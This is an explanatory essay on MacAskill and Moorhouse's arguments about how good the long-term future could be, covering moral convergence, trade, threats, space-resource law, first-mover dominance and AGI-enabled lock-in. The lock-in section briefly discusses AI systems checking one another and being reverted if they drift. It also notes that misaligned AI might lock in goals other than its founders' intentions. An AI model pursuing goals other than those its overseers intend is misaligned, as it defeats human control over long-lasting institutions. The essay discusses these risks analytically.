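Moorhouse and MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all of them wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this future could still miss nearly all the value it could have achieved, though most people would think it was about as good as things could get.

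They measure the value of a future by comparing it with a gamble. Extinction counts as 0, and a "best feasible future", meaning one as good as the luckiest 1 in 10,000, counts as 1. A future is worth 0.3 if having it for certain is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. A "eutopia" scores at least 0.9, and a "mostly-great" future at least 0.5.

The definition makes their claim much harder to accept than it first sounds. Anyone who puts common-sense utopia below 0.5 has to think it worse than a coin toss between the best feasible future and human extinction. Forethought's newsletter summary goes further, comparing a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their intuitions strongly favour the guarantee but conclude that those intuitions are mistaken. They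 add that someone who thinks a gamble better need not take it, since it may be wrong to run such risks with other people's lives.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue partly from history. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, and often even the victims didn't recognise them as wrong. These practices came from moral beliefs, not a shortage of resources, so abundance alone need not end them. The two authors think we are living through a moral catastrophe now. They point mainly to the tens of billions of farmed animals that live in misery every year, but people with other values can supply their own examples. An opponent of abortion can point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and a cosmopolitan to the millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases.

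The inhabitants of common-sense utopia could make mistakes just as large without noticing. They might:

- own digital minds as property, or give them votes and lose everything distinctively human
- choose the wrong balance between the number of people and how well each of them lives
- ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as governments now ban most recreational drugs
- fill the galaxy with copies of one excellent life, when variety was part of what mattered
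- use up resources early because they care less about later centuries

The last mistake can be enormous. Someone who values each year 2% less than the one before would accept a benefit next year in return for losing half as much every year from 2300 onwards. Over a million years, that costs about 500,000 times what it gains. (In Moorhouse and MacAskill's version the losses begin in 2250, which is slightly too soon for the arithmetic to work.)

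They argue that these questions often leave no safe choice that would be nearly the best on most reasonable moral views, and they don't claim to know the right answer to any of them. We may overlook this because people tend to think life would be almost perfect if they got one more thing, then want something else once they get it.

All this can wrongly make common-sense utopia sound like a failure. Answering readers' questions in *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse said that measuring futures as fractions of the best one has a "missing mood", because a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best sounds barren. Yet its joy and freedom would be real, and could dwarf all the good people have enjoyed so far.

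### Why one mistake can cost so much

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future might be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 100%. If so, a future that scores 50% on each of five independent factors would achieve about 3% of its potential value (0.5⁵).

| Scores on five factors | Average score | Value achieved |
|---|---|---|
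| 50% on all five | 50% | 3% |
| 100% on four, 10% on one | 82% | 10% |
| 87% on all five | 87% | 50% |
| 90% on all five | 90% | 59% |
| 98% on all five | 98% | 90% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill also draw the scores at random, with every score from 0 to 100% equally likely. The average future again achieves about 3%, and half of all futures achieve less than 1%.

They compare this with personal well-being. Someone with good health, friends and money but severe depression may have a life much closer to ordinary than to excellent. The comparison supports a weaker claim than the model does, because depression rarely removes all the value from a life, while in the model a score near zero on any factor removes nearly all the value from a future.

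The model also assumes that the factors vary independently, in which case only about one future in 1,300 achieves more than half of what it could. But a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably be better than average on the other factors too. If the five scores always rose and fell together, 13% of futures would achieve more than half, and the average future would achieve 17%.

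The number of factors is also arbitrary. Counting freedom of speech and freedom of movement separately would halve the average without changing anything in the world. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reader's critique, accepts the multiplication and suggests that there might be hundreds of factors. With even a hundred, the average future would achieve less than one part in 10³⁰ of the possible value. Such numbers look more like a reason to distrust the model's numbers than a reason to think, as the critique does, that improving the future could be astronomically more important than making sure there is one. The model does show how a civilisation could do well on most things and still lose most of the value.

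The critique's better point is that factors between 0 and 100% can never score a future as worse than extinction. Yet people might spread suffering wildlife across the galaxy or mistreat digital minds on a vast scale. If so, making humanity more powerful could do harm. Moorhouse said in the discussion thread that he and MacAskill left such futures out to keep the argument focused, not because they think them unlikely or unimportant.

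### How much space is enough?

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view *fussy* if few plausible futures count as mostly great, and *easygoing* if many do. Which kind you hold depends largely on whether you think a second galaxy of good lives is worth as much as the first.

On a *linear* view, value rises in proportion to resources. The total view of population ethics is the standard example. Moorhouse and MacAskill count about 20 billion galaxies within reach, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the value it could. On a *bounded* view, value levels off towards a ceiling. The table gives an example of each. In its bounded example, one solar system of common-sense utopia is worth half the maximum, and each further one closes half of the remaining gap.

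| What people settle | Value if it is linear | Value if it levels off |
|---|---|---|
| The solar system | about 1 part in 10²² | 50% |
| Ten star systems | about 1 part in 10²¹ | 99.9% |
| The Milky Way | 1 part in 20 billion | almost 100% |
| Every reachable galaxy | 100% | 100% |

On this bounded view, people could get nearly everything worth having without going beyond the nearest few stars. If the upper limit on value were slightly lower, Earth alone would be nearly enough. On the linear view, almost everything worth having depends on galaxies that nobody could reach for millions of years.

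On linear views, the value of the future also depends heavily on how people use the galaxies. Some arrangement of matter must produce the most value per unit of energy, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect it to produce far more than nearly all the alternatives. They cite Dostoevsky, who wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life, though they doubt he would really have given up that much. In a survey they cite, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. People can't measure intensity well from memory, but the evidence suggests that filling the galaxies with ordinarily happy people could waste most of the possible value.

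Many people will find linear views fanatical, since on these views a 0.001% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is about 10¹⁷ times as good as a guaranteed common-sense utopia. That is a reason to prefer a view with a ceiling on value, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most such views are also fussy.

If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which may be infinite and full of other civilisations, then anything humanity adds is a tiny change to a huge total. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so in practice the view is linear. To avoid this, the ceiling has to apply to the difference that humanity makes.

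One way to count bad things is to cap goods and bads separately, at matching limits, and then subtract the bads from the goods. Suppose, on the bounded view in the table, that people live around all 10²² reachable stars and everything is perfect except in one system, which is as bad as a common-sense utopia is good. The goods score almost 100% and the bads 50%, so that one system roughly halves the value of the whole future. Many people also think there is no limit to how bad suffering can get, in which case even fewer futures would score well.

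The other way is to subtract the bads from the goods and then apply the ceiling. This gives a truly easygoing view, on which the bad system hardly matters. But suppose a future contains a million galaxies of misery and just enough galaxies of happiness to cancel them out, so that it is worth no more than extinction. Oddly, adding one solar system of common-sense utopia would raise its value to 50%. If there is no limit to how bad things can get, the view may also favour human extinction, since even a small chance of a terrible future outweighs a large chance of a splendid one.

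Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think the easygoing views are a small and implausible group. But every view here has at least one consequence that most people would reject. If someone is more confident that common-sense utopia would be nearly ideal than they are in any formula for adding up the value of galaxies, they can reasonably keep that judgement and look for a better formula.

Finding a compromise between these views is hard. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option, which offers a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and small chances of eutopia and extinction, with a risky one that offers a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The safe option wins easily if they score every view on the same scale, with extinction at 0 and the best future at 1, but the risky option wins easily if they match the scales using the judgements the views share.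 They don't claim to know which method is right.

### Would people come to agree?

People can hit a narrow target by aiming for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would aim for the best future in the same way. For that to happen, most people with power would have to reach the right moral view and want to act on it. A surprising number of people who read their drafts thought this so likely that even a world dictator would have a good chance of achieving the best future.

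In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary posted for discussion, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call such agreement "pretty unlikely". People agree today that health and wealth are good partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. They also have reasons to conform. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and small differences between their views could grow as they do more, just as two walkers who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

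Past moral progress may not be a good reason to expect more agreement in the future. People with modern values will naturally think that history has moved in the right direction, because it moved towards their own values. Much past progress also came from groups that fought for their own interests. Chickens can't do that, and digital minds might not if their makers train them never to complain.

Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but people would still have to want the advice. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to get things done, not whether their own values are wrong. Joe Carlsmith raises a deeper doubt in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself who has reflected and grown far beyond anything human, and asks why he should defer to this being if its wishes seem alien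 to him.

Wealth would not necessarily make people generous either, because the very rich might not run out of selfish things to buy. People who owned a galaxy might want more galaxies, or bigger monuments than their rivals have. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires own $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

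Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument is a dilemma. If there are objective moral truths, they may be strange and demanding, and people may avoid learning them or may not care once they do. If there are none, nothing would lead people who start from different values to converge. Even two committed hedonists would have to agree on exactly which experience is best, out of a vast range that nobody has had. Some readers replied that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what they want too. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this prediction to a six-year-old's certainty that a classmate will be a best friend for ever.

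In a comment on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, OscarD expected more agreement. He argued that people who are richer, happier and safer have more time and energy to think about ethics. He thought most people follow whatever morality polite society requires, but a few really search for the truth and might, over many generations, slowly lead everyone else toward it.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Moorhouse and MacAskill model reflection as a random walk, in which the distance people drift grows only with the square root of the number of steps. The distance a steady pull moves them grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the pull is a hundredth as strong as each random step, the two distances are equal after 10,000 steps, and after a million steps the pull has moved people ten times as far as the drift. So even a weak pull towards the truth would eventually outweigh the drift, provided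 that everybody feels it and nothing stops the process early.

Moorhouse doubted that people would be drawn towards the truth. He replied that other ideas may spread better than true ones, even among people who reason very well, and that the ultra-rich seem to treat ethics as one leisure activity among many. OscarD thought it unlikely that the truth would actively put people off, unless it turned out to be very complicated. Another reader, commenting on Forethought's newsletter, suggested that more intelligent people would at least stop being overconfident about their moral views. The reply was that knowing what is right doesn't guarantee doing it. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* questions the assumption, shared by both sides, that people discover moral truth through reflection. If they discover it through something more like a moral sense, an AI without that sense could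 reflect forever without getting closer to the truth.

Perhaps people could reach a good future without aiming for it. Humanity grew rich although hardly anyone was trying to enrich it, because trade made it profitable to be useful to others. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that self-interest could make life far better than it is now. But nobody profits from the happiness of people who don't yet exist, and an owner may profit from digital servants whether or not their lives are good.

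### What trade could do, and what threats could undo

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most likely route to a near-best future requires only some people to have the right values, as long as they can trade with everyone else. For example, environmentalists might want to protect Earth, while utilitarians want as much happiness as possible anywhere. If the environmentalists get Earth and the utilitarians get the distant galaxies, both get almost everything they want. Groups could also share a place. If one cares about bliss and another about wisdom, they might create beings that are both blissful and wise. AI could make such deals much easier by finding them and writing unbreakable contracts.

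Trade works best between people who want different things. Two believers who both think worship matters most, but worship different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Groups with linear values have the same problem, since each wants every galaxy for its own exact purpose. Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough guess is that if one person in a hundred is altruistic, altruists will make up about one in ten of the people with linear values. The other nine in ten would want the galaxies for themselves or for some misguided cause.

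People who are still fairly poor might happily give up their share of the distant galaxies in exchange for a long and comfortable life. Once they have that, they may want the galaxies as well. This is a reason to make deals early, but doing so could lock in the wishes of people who have hardly begun to reflect.

Trade also requires that enough different people have power. Suppose 1% of people have the right values. If ten people chosen at random end up running the world, there is a 90% chance that none of them has those values. OscarD pointed out that people with the right values would still hold 1% of the power on average, because they would hold far more in the lucky cases. But if trade lets them achieve much more with their first 1% of power than with the next 1%, the lucky cases don't make up for the unlucky ones. MacAskill replied that this was the argument he had meant to make. In practice,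 people who seize power probably have worse values than people chosen at random. A majority can also block trade by banning something it hardly cares about but a minority values highly.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more worried about threats. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to torture many animals unless Bob hands over his resources. If he gives in, she uses them for things he thinks are worthless, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob is worse off than if Alice had never existed. The unbreakable contracts that make trade easier would also make her threat believable.

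Carrying out even a few threats could ruin an otherwise excellent future. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats and use the other 99% perfectly. If bad things count as much as good ones, the future is 98% as good as it could be. If bad things count a hundred times as much, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, slightly worse than extinction. Laws against threats might prevent this, but lawmakers would have to define what counts as a threat. Most legal systems punish blackmail, but they let people demand money by saying how unhappy they will be without it. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied the problem deeply, and that few people write about it publicly because describing threats can make them more likely.

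Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if people could prevent such threats, trade would produce a mostly-great future on every kind of view they consider except the linear ones. If humanity survives, MacAskill expects the future to achieve 5% to 10% of what it could. He once put the figure below 1%, and raised it largely because of the arguments about trade.

MacAskill concludes from this that improving the future could add far more value than making survival certain. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and the future is worth 10% of the best one if it does. Removing all the remaining risk would add 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. Making the future perfect whenever humanity survives would add 80% of 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. The comparison leaves out how hard each task is, and MacAskill considers the difficulty of improving the far future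 the strongest objection to his approach. A world government with unlimited resources could start reducing the risk to survival by regulating dangerous laboratories, but it would hardly know where to start on making the future perfect.

### Is the best future the right target?

Some critics accept most of this and see it as a reason to stop aiming for the best. In the discussion thread, one reader responded to Moorhouse and MacAskill's image of eutopia as a small island that humanity is trying to sail to, and that they estimate the ship will probably miss. The reader would rather improve the ship, so that society keeps moving into better waters even if it never reaches the island. He cited the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) that we understand societies like our own much better than distant ideal ones, and that pursuing an ideal can mean giving up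 improvements within easier reach.

MacAskill's position is closer to this view than the island metaphor suggests. He thinks it would be a great mistake to commit to any particular vision now, and wants people to aim first for "viatopia", a state in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can thrive, and society makes its big decisions thoughtfully. The disagreement is over whether to stop after reaching a very good place. People who stopped there would lose little if value levels off, but nearly everything if value is linear, in which case MacAskill would want them to keep looking.

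In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argues that no single kind of society would be best for people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the Buddha. He proposes a *framework for utopia*, in which people can form whatever communities they like and try to persuade others to join. No community may force anyone to join or stop anyone from leaving. A community can be communist, monastic or strict about sex, as long as its members have chosen it. A central authority settles disputes between communities and protects the right to leave.

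He also argues that nobody knows enough about people to design the best society in advance, so it is better to let them try many kinds and abandon the ones they dislike. Space seems ideal for this, because every community could have its own habitat, or even its own star.

Nozick's framework might also help with a disagreement that Moorhouse described in the discussion thread. Some people think a great future must stay recognisably human, and would find a future run by AI successors empty, however wisely they behaved. Others, such as the writer Dan Faggella, hope for a "worthy successor" very different from us. Moorhouse thinks the two camps might compromise, and under Nozick's rules each could have its own worlds.

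MacAskill also wants a world with many moral views, but mainly as a way to find and reach the best future. For Nozick, letting people live as they choose is the goal, and he would not withdraw that freedom if they chose badly. Someone with a linear view could therefore see Nozick's utopia as a disaster in which billions of communities use their galaxies for pastimes such as golf.

Advanced technology also weakens the framework's main safeguard, which is to improve communities by letting people leave bad ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people may be able to engineer their children to be satisfied with mediocre lives, and those children would then have no wish to leave. Digital minds may have no way to leave if somebody else owns the computers they run on. Nozick admitted that children pose a problem, since they haven't chosen their community and may not know what else exists. Even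 adults with the right to leave would need a starship if their world were several light-years from its neighbours.

Communities would also need somewhere to settle. Under Nozick's theory of property, people may keep unowned things they take if doing so doesn't leave others worse off. The first community to launch probes might claim a whole galaxy on this basis, arguing that nobody else had been using it.

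## Who may claim resources beyond Earth, and for how long?

International law forbids a government to claim a galaxy, even one that nobody else is using. Article II of the United Nations' *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* of January 1967, usually called the Outer Space Treaty, bars "national appropriation" of outer space, the Moon and other celestial bodies by claim of sovereignty, occupation or any other means. More than 110 countries have ratified the treaty, including all the major spacefaring ones, according to International Business Times' *Who Owns the Moon?*.

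Lawyers disagree about whether the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation stops anyone from digging up part of the Moon and selling it. Supporters of mining compare it to fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the ocean but a crew owns its catch. Opponents point to Article VI, which makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires states to authorise and supervise them. An article in The Space Review concludes that if a space agency may not appropriate something, a company from the same country may not either.

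American law has favoured space miners since 2015. Under the US Code's *Asteroid resource and space resource rights* (2019), a citizen who recovers resources in space may own, use and sell them, subject to the country's international obligations. That condition does not resolve the dispute, which is about what those obligations are. Article 1 of the Luxembourg Space Agency's *Law of July 20th 2017* (2017) reads in full, "Space resources are capable of being owned", though companies still need written permission from ministers before collecting them. A UN official quoted in the Daily Tribune's *UN official tackles space law challenges at UP* (2026) lists Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Brazil among the other countries with laws on space resources.

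In 2020 the United States also launched the Artemis Accords, nonbinding principles for exploring the Moon. Countries that sign them accept that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation, and that operators may set up "safety zones" around their work. International Business Times reports that 76 countries have signed, and that critics say the accords bypass the United Nations and favour American mining interests. Agreement among so many governments on how to read the Outer Space Treaty carries some legal weight, because courts look at how the parties to a treaty apply it. But other parties still object. In 2025 some members of the UN's space committee argued that national mining laws were incompatible with Article II of the treaty, according to the National Space Society's *COPUOS 2025 Report* (2025).

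The UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979), or Moon Agreement, makes the resources of the solar system beyond Earth "the common heritage of mankind". Nobody may own resources that are still "in place". The parties also promise to set up an international regime for mining when it is about to become feasible, and to share the benefits equitably. Only 17 countries joined. According to Antena 3's *Cine deține Luna?*, the United States, the Soviet Union and China stayed out, and the biggest powers did not want to share their technology or any future profits.

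### An asteroid, then a planet

Suppose an American company sends self-copying machines to an asteroid a kilometre across. The asteroid weighs about 1.4 billion tonnes, less than the world's annual steel production, and the main asteroid belt probably has more than a million others as big. The machines carry the rock away load by load until none is left.

Under American law, the company owns each load it obtains. It never claims the asteroid, so on the permissive reading of Article II it has appropriated nothing, even though it ends up owning every part of a celestial body. On the strict reading, it broke the treaty when it took the first load. The Moon Agreement would require a shared regime before mining on this scale, but it doesn't bind the United States.

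The company's machines then move on to Mercury. The Outer Space Treaty doesn't define "celestial body" or distinguish a boulder from a planet, so the same arguments apply. American law defines a space resource as anything non-living found in place in outer space, and another article in The Space Review points out that this definition seems to include land. If it does, all 330 billion billion tonnes of Mercury would count as a space resource.

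The permissive reading is much harder to defend when it is used to justify dismantling a whole planet, though. A government that objected to the loss of Mercury would have a good case, because the Outer Space Treaty guarantees every state free access to all areas of celestial bodies, which would be impossible if the planet no longer existed. The treaty also requires states to act with "due regard" for one another's interests, and to consult the others before doing anything they have reason to think would interfere harmfully with peaceful activities in space.

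The Outer Space Treaty would be hard to enforce against an American company that was taking Mercury apart. The treaty creates no court, inspectors or police. The United States would have to supervise the company and might also be the main beneficiary. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both sides accept its jurisdiction, and the United States can veto action by the Security Council. Other countries may visit the company's stations on a basis of reciprocity, which isn't much help to a country with no stations of its own. That right covers installations on celestial bodies, so it arguably lapses once the company's machines have turned the planet into mirrors orbiting the Sun. Any party can leave the treaty at a year's notice, while dismantling Mercury would take about three decades on Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions.

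Other governments could still punish the company on Earth by freezing its assets, refusing its products or arresting its executives. This would work as long as the company needed customers, suppliers or a headquarters here.

The case also raises questions the drafters did not provide for. Under Article VIII, owners keep the objects they construct on a celestial body. That is sensible for a base built by astronauts, but with self-copying machines, the company would own every copy descended from the first machine, without limit. Liability is less clear, because Article VII makes a state liable for damage done by objects it launches, and nobody launched the copies from Earth.

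Sunlight is a bigger omission. A complete sphere of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun would leave Earth in the dark. Article IX protects Earth's environment only from harm caused by bringing in extraterrestrial matter, so it doesn't cover blocked sunlight. General international law against harming other countries would presumably apply, and leaving a gap for Earth would reduce the company's energy by only about one part in two billion. Still, it seems unwise to rely on these considerations instead of an explicit rule.

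### What the UN is working on

A working group of the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space is drafting principles for mining in space. Its five-year plan ends in 2027, according to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs page *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*. The committee would then have to accept the principles by consensus, which gives every member a veto, before the General Assembly could adopt them.

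The United Nations' *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025) separates topics on which members broadly share an understanding from those on which they don't. The topics they haven't agreed on include nearly everything that matters in the Mercury case:

- whether extracting resources amounts to appropriation
- whether a state may declare a safety zone around a mine
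- whether miners must avoid destroying a celestial body
- whether different kinds of celestial body need different rules

Even the less disputed half of the draft seems to be written for small mines. It would require states to restore mined areas to their original condition as far as practicable, but little restoration would be practicable for a planet that had been turned into a cloud of mirrors. A passage in square brackets, which mark wording that members haven't settled, would exclude solar energy from the definition of a space resource. That is harmless for a mine on the Moon, but it leaves out the main thing a Dyson swarm collects.

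Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) notes that, in the draft of October 2025, there was still no common understanding on the clause about whether extracting resources counts as appropriation. By April 2026 the working group was going through the text in order, starting with the preamble and definitions. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, the group's chair, Steven Freeland, planned to circulate a consolidated draft by early September and hold the next meeting on 24 September. He hoped for consensus by 2027.

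Consensus would not give anyone new enforcement powers. Freeland and Ahmed's July 2025 revision, *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, includes bracketed wording under which the principles would create no legally binding rights or obligations. One member proposed that states consider a special international body to ensure compliance, but the group had not yet discussed this in detail.

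Slow progress on voluntary rules may be tolerable if the first mines are small. Hoffman, the UN official quoted in the Daily Tribune, worries mainly about countries getting in each other's way on the few parts of the Moon they all want, while MacAskill worries about a much larger problem.

### Outgrowing everyone else

MacAskill's essay *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) argues that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could make it permanent by taking unowned resources in the solar system. Since almost none of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, the first state, company or group able to take space resources on a large scale (the *first mover*) could come to dominate everyone else without attacking anyone.

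In a hypothetical example, two countries each start out using ten trillion watts, about half of what humanity uses now. The leader automates its industry and doubles its output every year, roughly the rate Binder estimates robots could achieve. The table compares it with a rival that grows 3% a year and with one that also starts doubling, but three years later. Figures are multiples of the starting size.

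| Year | Leader | Rival growing at 3% | Rival that copies after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.3 | 140 |
| 14 | 16,000 | 1.5 | 2,200 |
| 45 | 35 trillion | 3.8 | 4.8 trillion |

After ten years the leader is more than 700 times as large as the slow rival. In year 14 it uses nearly as much power as all the sunlight that falls on Earth, and in year 45 nearly as much as the Sun gives off. (On Mercury the growth might well be slower, for the reasons given earlier, but the comparison would be similar.)

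One objection is that a rival would copy the leader and catch up. This is true if both countries stay on Earth. If each is entitled to half the sunlight, for example, the leader reaches its limit in about thirteen years and the copier about three years later, which makes them equal again.

In space the limit is so distant that copying only stops the relative gap from growing. The copier in the table is always about one-seventh as large as the leader. If each keeps whatever it takes, the leader ends up with 88% of the Sun's output. A one-year lead would give the leader about two-thirds, and a five-year lead about 97%. The leader's advantage depends on how many times industry doubles during its lead, so if industry doubled every week, as in Davidson and MacAskill's fast case, a three-month lead would make the leader about 8,000 times as large as the copier.

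But these figures assume that the copier never grows faster than the leader. It might grow faster, because it can learn from the leader's mistakes, steal its designs or buy its machines. If the copier doubled about every eleven months instead of every twelve, it would catch up in roughly thirty years, while most of the Sun's output was still unclaimed. Small differences in growth, which nobody can predict, greatly change the result, so the calculation shows only that a short lead could become permanent.

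Another reason for doubt is that rockets take off from Earth, where governments can seize a launch site or refuse a licence. A company that moved first would also have staff, offices and bank accounts within some government's reach. MacAskill himself expects governments to find industrial growth easier to regulate than software, at least early on, because it is slower and visibly changes the physical world.

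Governments might not have long to intervene. A seed factory of about 100 tonnes needs only one or a few launches, and once its descendants can make everything they need, controlling launch sites no longer helps. Governments would also have to act quickly against a company at home. If a company starts as 1% of a country's economy and doubles every year while the rest grows at 3%, it would match the rest in size in about seven years, only slightly longer than the period covered by the UN working group's whole plan.

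States could also use force. For its first few years, a factory on Mercury would be small, fragile and not much richer than the countries it threatened. Anyone who accepted MacAskill's argument would have a strong reason to attack it before it grew, though its owner may not need to attack anyone. A race for space resources could therefore cause a war on Earth even if every country would rather trade.

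Energy near the Sun also may not give its owner power over people on Earth. The owner would have to turn it into something that others want or fear, such as weapons or the results of research done with billions of times as much computing as anyone else has. An owner with a billionfold advantage seems likely to manage that. But if the copier had a one-seventh share, each side could probably still destroy whatever the other valued most, so the larger side would have to take the smaller one seriously.

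### How an early holding could last

Early claims to land can pay off for centuries. In 1677 an English baronet married the heiress to some marshy fields west of London. The fields became Mayfair and Belgravia, and his descendants, the Dukes of Westminster, still own much of both. They kept the land because English courts and police protected it, whereas the owner of a Dyson swarm might be able to protect it without anyone else's help.

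MacAskill expects the default rule for space to be "seizers keepers", under which whoever grabs resources first keeps them indefinitely. Few institutions have lasted even a thousand years, but in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution run by AGI could pursue a fixed set of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

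Institutions have usually changed because people forgot or reinterpreted the founders' wishes, officials disobeyed, or outsiders or rebels overthrew the institutions themselves. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AGI could deal with each of these problems. Computers can store information without errors for as long as somebody maintains enough copies. Because a written constitution might be vague about new cases, the institution could also store whole minds that understood the founders' wishes, which it could wake up and consult. AIs could do the work of officials and soldiers, check each other, and return to a saved version if they began to drift. An institution with overwhelming power would have little to fear from rebels or rivals.

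Keeping several copies of a stored mind can make it last far longer. Suppose a stored mind has one chance in a thousand of becoming corrupted each year. A single copy would last about a thousand years on average. If the institution instead keeps eleven copies and every year repairs any that disagree with the majority, the founders' goals are lost only if at least six copies fail in the same way in the same year. If failures are independent, the chance of even six failing in the same year, in any way, is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or once in two million billion years.

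This calculation depends on the copies failing independently, but identical minds share the same flaws, so an argument or a computer virus that corrupts one copy may corrupt all eleven on the same day. An institution could use different kinds of minds instead, but they might disagree about new cases even if none had drifted, and the institution would have to decide which, if any, had. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also assume that people will have learned to make AI systems pursue the goals they are given. If not, an AI might still lock in something, but not what the founders wanted.

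MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) gives further reasons why whoever holds power soon after AGI might keep it. Rulers who never age, or who can copy themselves, would not have to hand power to successors with different ideas. People may be able to choose the values of the generations that follow them. New technology has repeatedly upset old powers, but it would stop doing so once there was little left to invent. Settling space could also fix the distribution of resources in place, because if a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, its first owners could keep it for as long as the star lasts.

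A sceptic can reply that people in every age have overestimated how long their arrangements would last. MacAskill answers that advanced technology might remove the forces that used to end old arrangements, such as death, invention and conquest. That is a good reason not to rely on history, but it doesn't rule out new forces taking their place. To last a million years on average, a holding can have no more than about a one-in-a-million chance of ending each year. Nobody could verify such a low figure in advance for any institution, especially one designed by minds we don't yet understand.

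Owners might also choose not to lock anything in, since people who know they could be wrong have a reason to keep their options open. A group of rulers who disagree might never settle on what to preserve. Lock-in can also be good, as a permanent ban on slavery would be.

Ownership may be easier to lock in than values. An owner could keep a galaxy for a million years while repeatedly changing its plans for it. So even someone who doubts that goals can last for millions of years has reason to care who gets the first claims.

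### Waiting before anyone claims

Several proposals would delay these decisions until people understand them better. MacAskill suggests putting off large-scale mining and settlement, either through a treaty or through decisions by the leading countries, above all the United States. The limits could apply to quantities, allowing a small mine on the Moon but not the dismantling of Mercury. They could also take effect only after a specified event, such as the space economy growing to 1% of the size of Earth's.

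Such a trigger should be easy to agree to now, since a government that thinks the idea is science fiction expects never to reach the trigger. Forethought's essay suggests adding a clause to new space laws that would make travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement. MacAskill thinks this clause could probably gain acceptance without much resistance. But everything has to be ready before the trigger is reached, because a space economy that starts at 1% of Earth's and doubles every year catches up in about seven years.

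Florian Rabitz and Xiao-Shan Yap, two governance scholars, want a delay for more immediate reasons. They have called for a moratorium on industrial use of the Moon until countries agree on limits. According to *Учёные призвали ввести мораторий на промышленную добычу ресурсов на Луне* (2026), they fear that mining would destroy scientifically valuable material and that the first countries to build large facilities would in practice control the land around them without claiming it.

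Tuccille (2026), in *In Space, Regulators Seek To Boldly Go Where No Bureaucrat Has Gone*, is among those who argue against waiting. He calls the Moon "a dead place where nobody currently does anything", and thinks that mining there should worry only investors and that red tape could stifle a new industry. His view is reasonable for a single excavator, but it doesn't address the possibility that the industry's owners could become more powerful than any government on Earth.

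A delay could fail because somebody cheats. MacAskill compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither did. When the same players meet repeatedly and can see what the others did last time, they have a reason to cooperate. Satellites can detect any large rocket launch, so cheating would be hard to hide at first. It would be easier to disguise a self-copying factory as a scientific mission, and if nobody found out for three years, the cheater would have the head start shown in the table.

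Temporary agreements are a milder way of keeping options open. MacAskill's example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. He says other countries were more willing to join the United States because the first arrangement was temporary. He also quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living.

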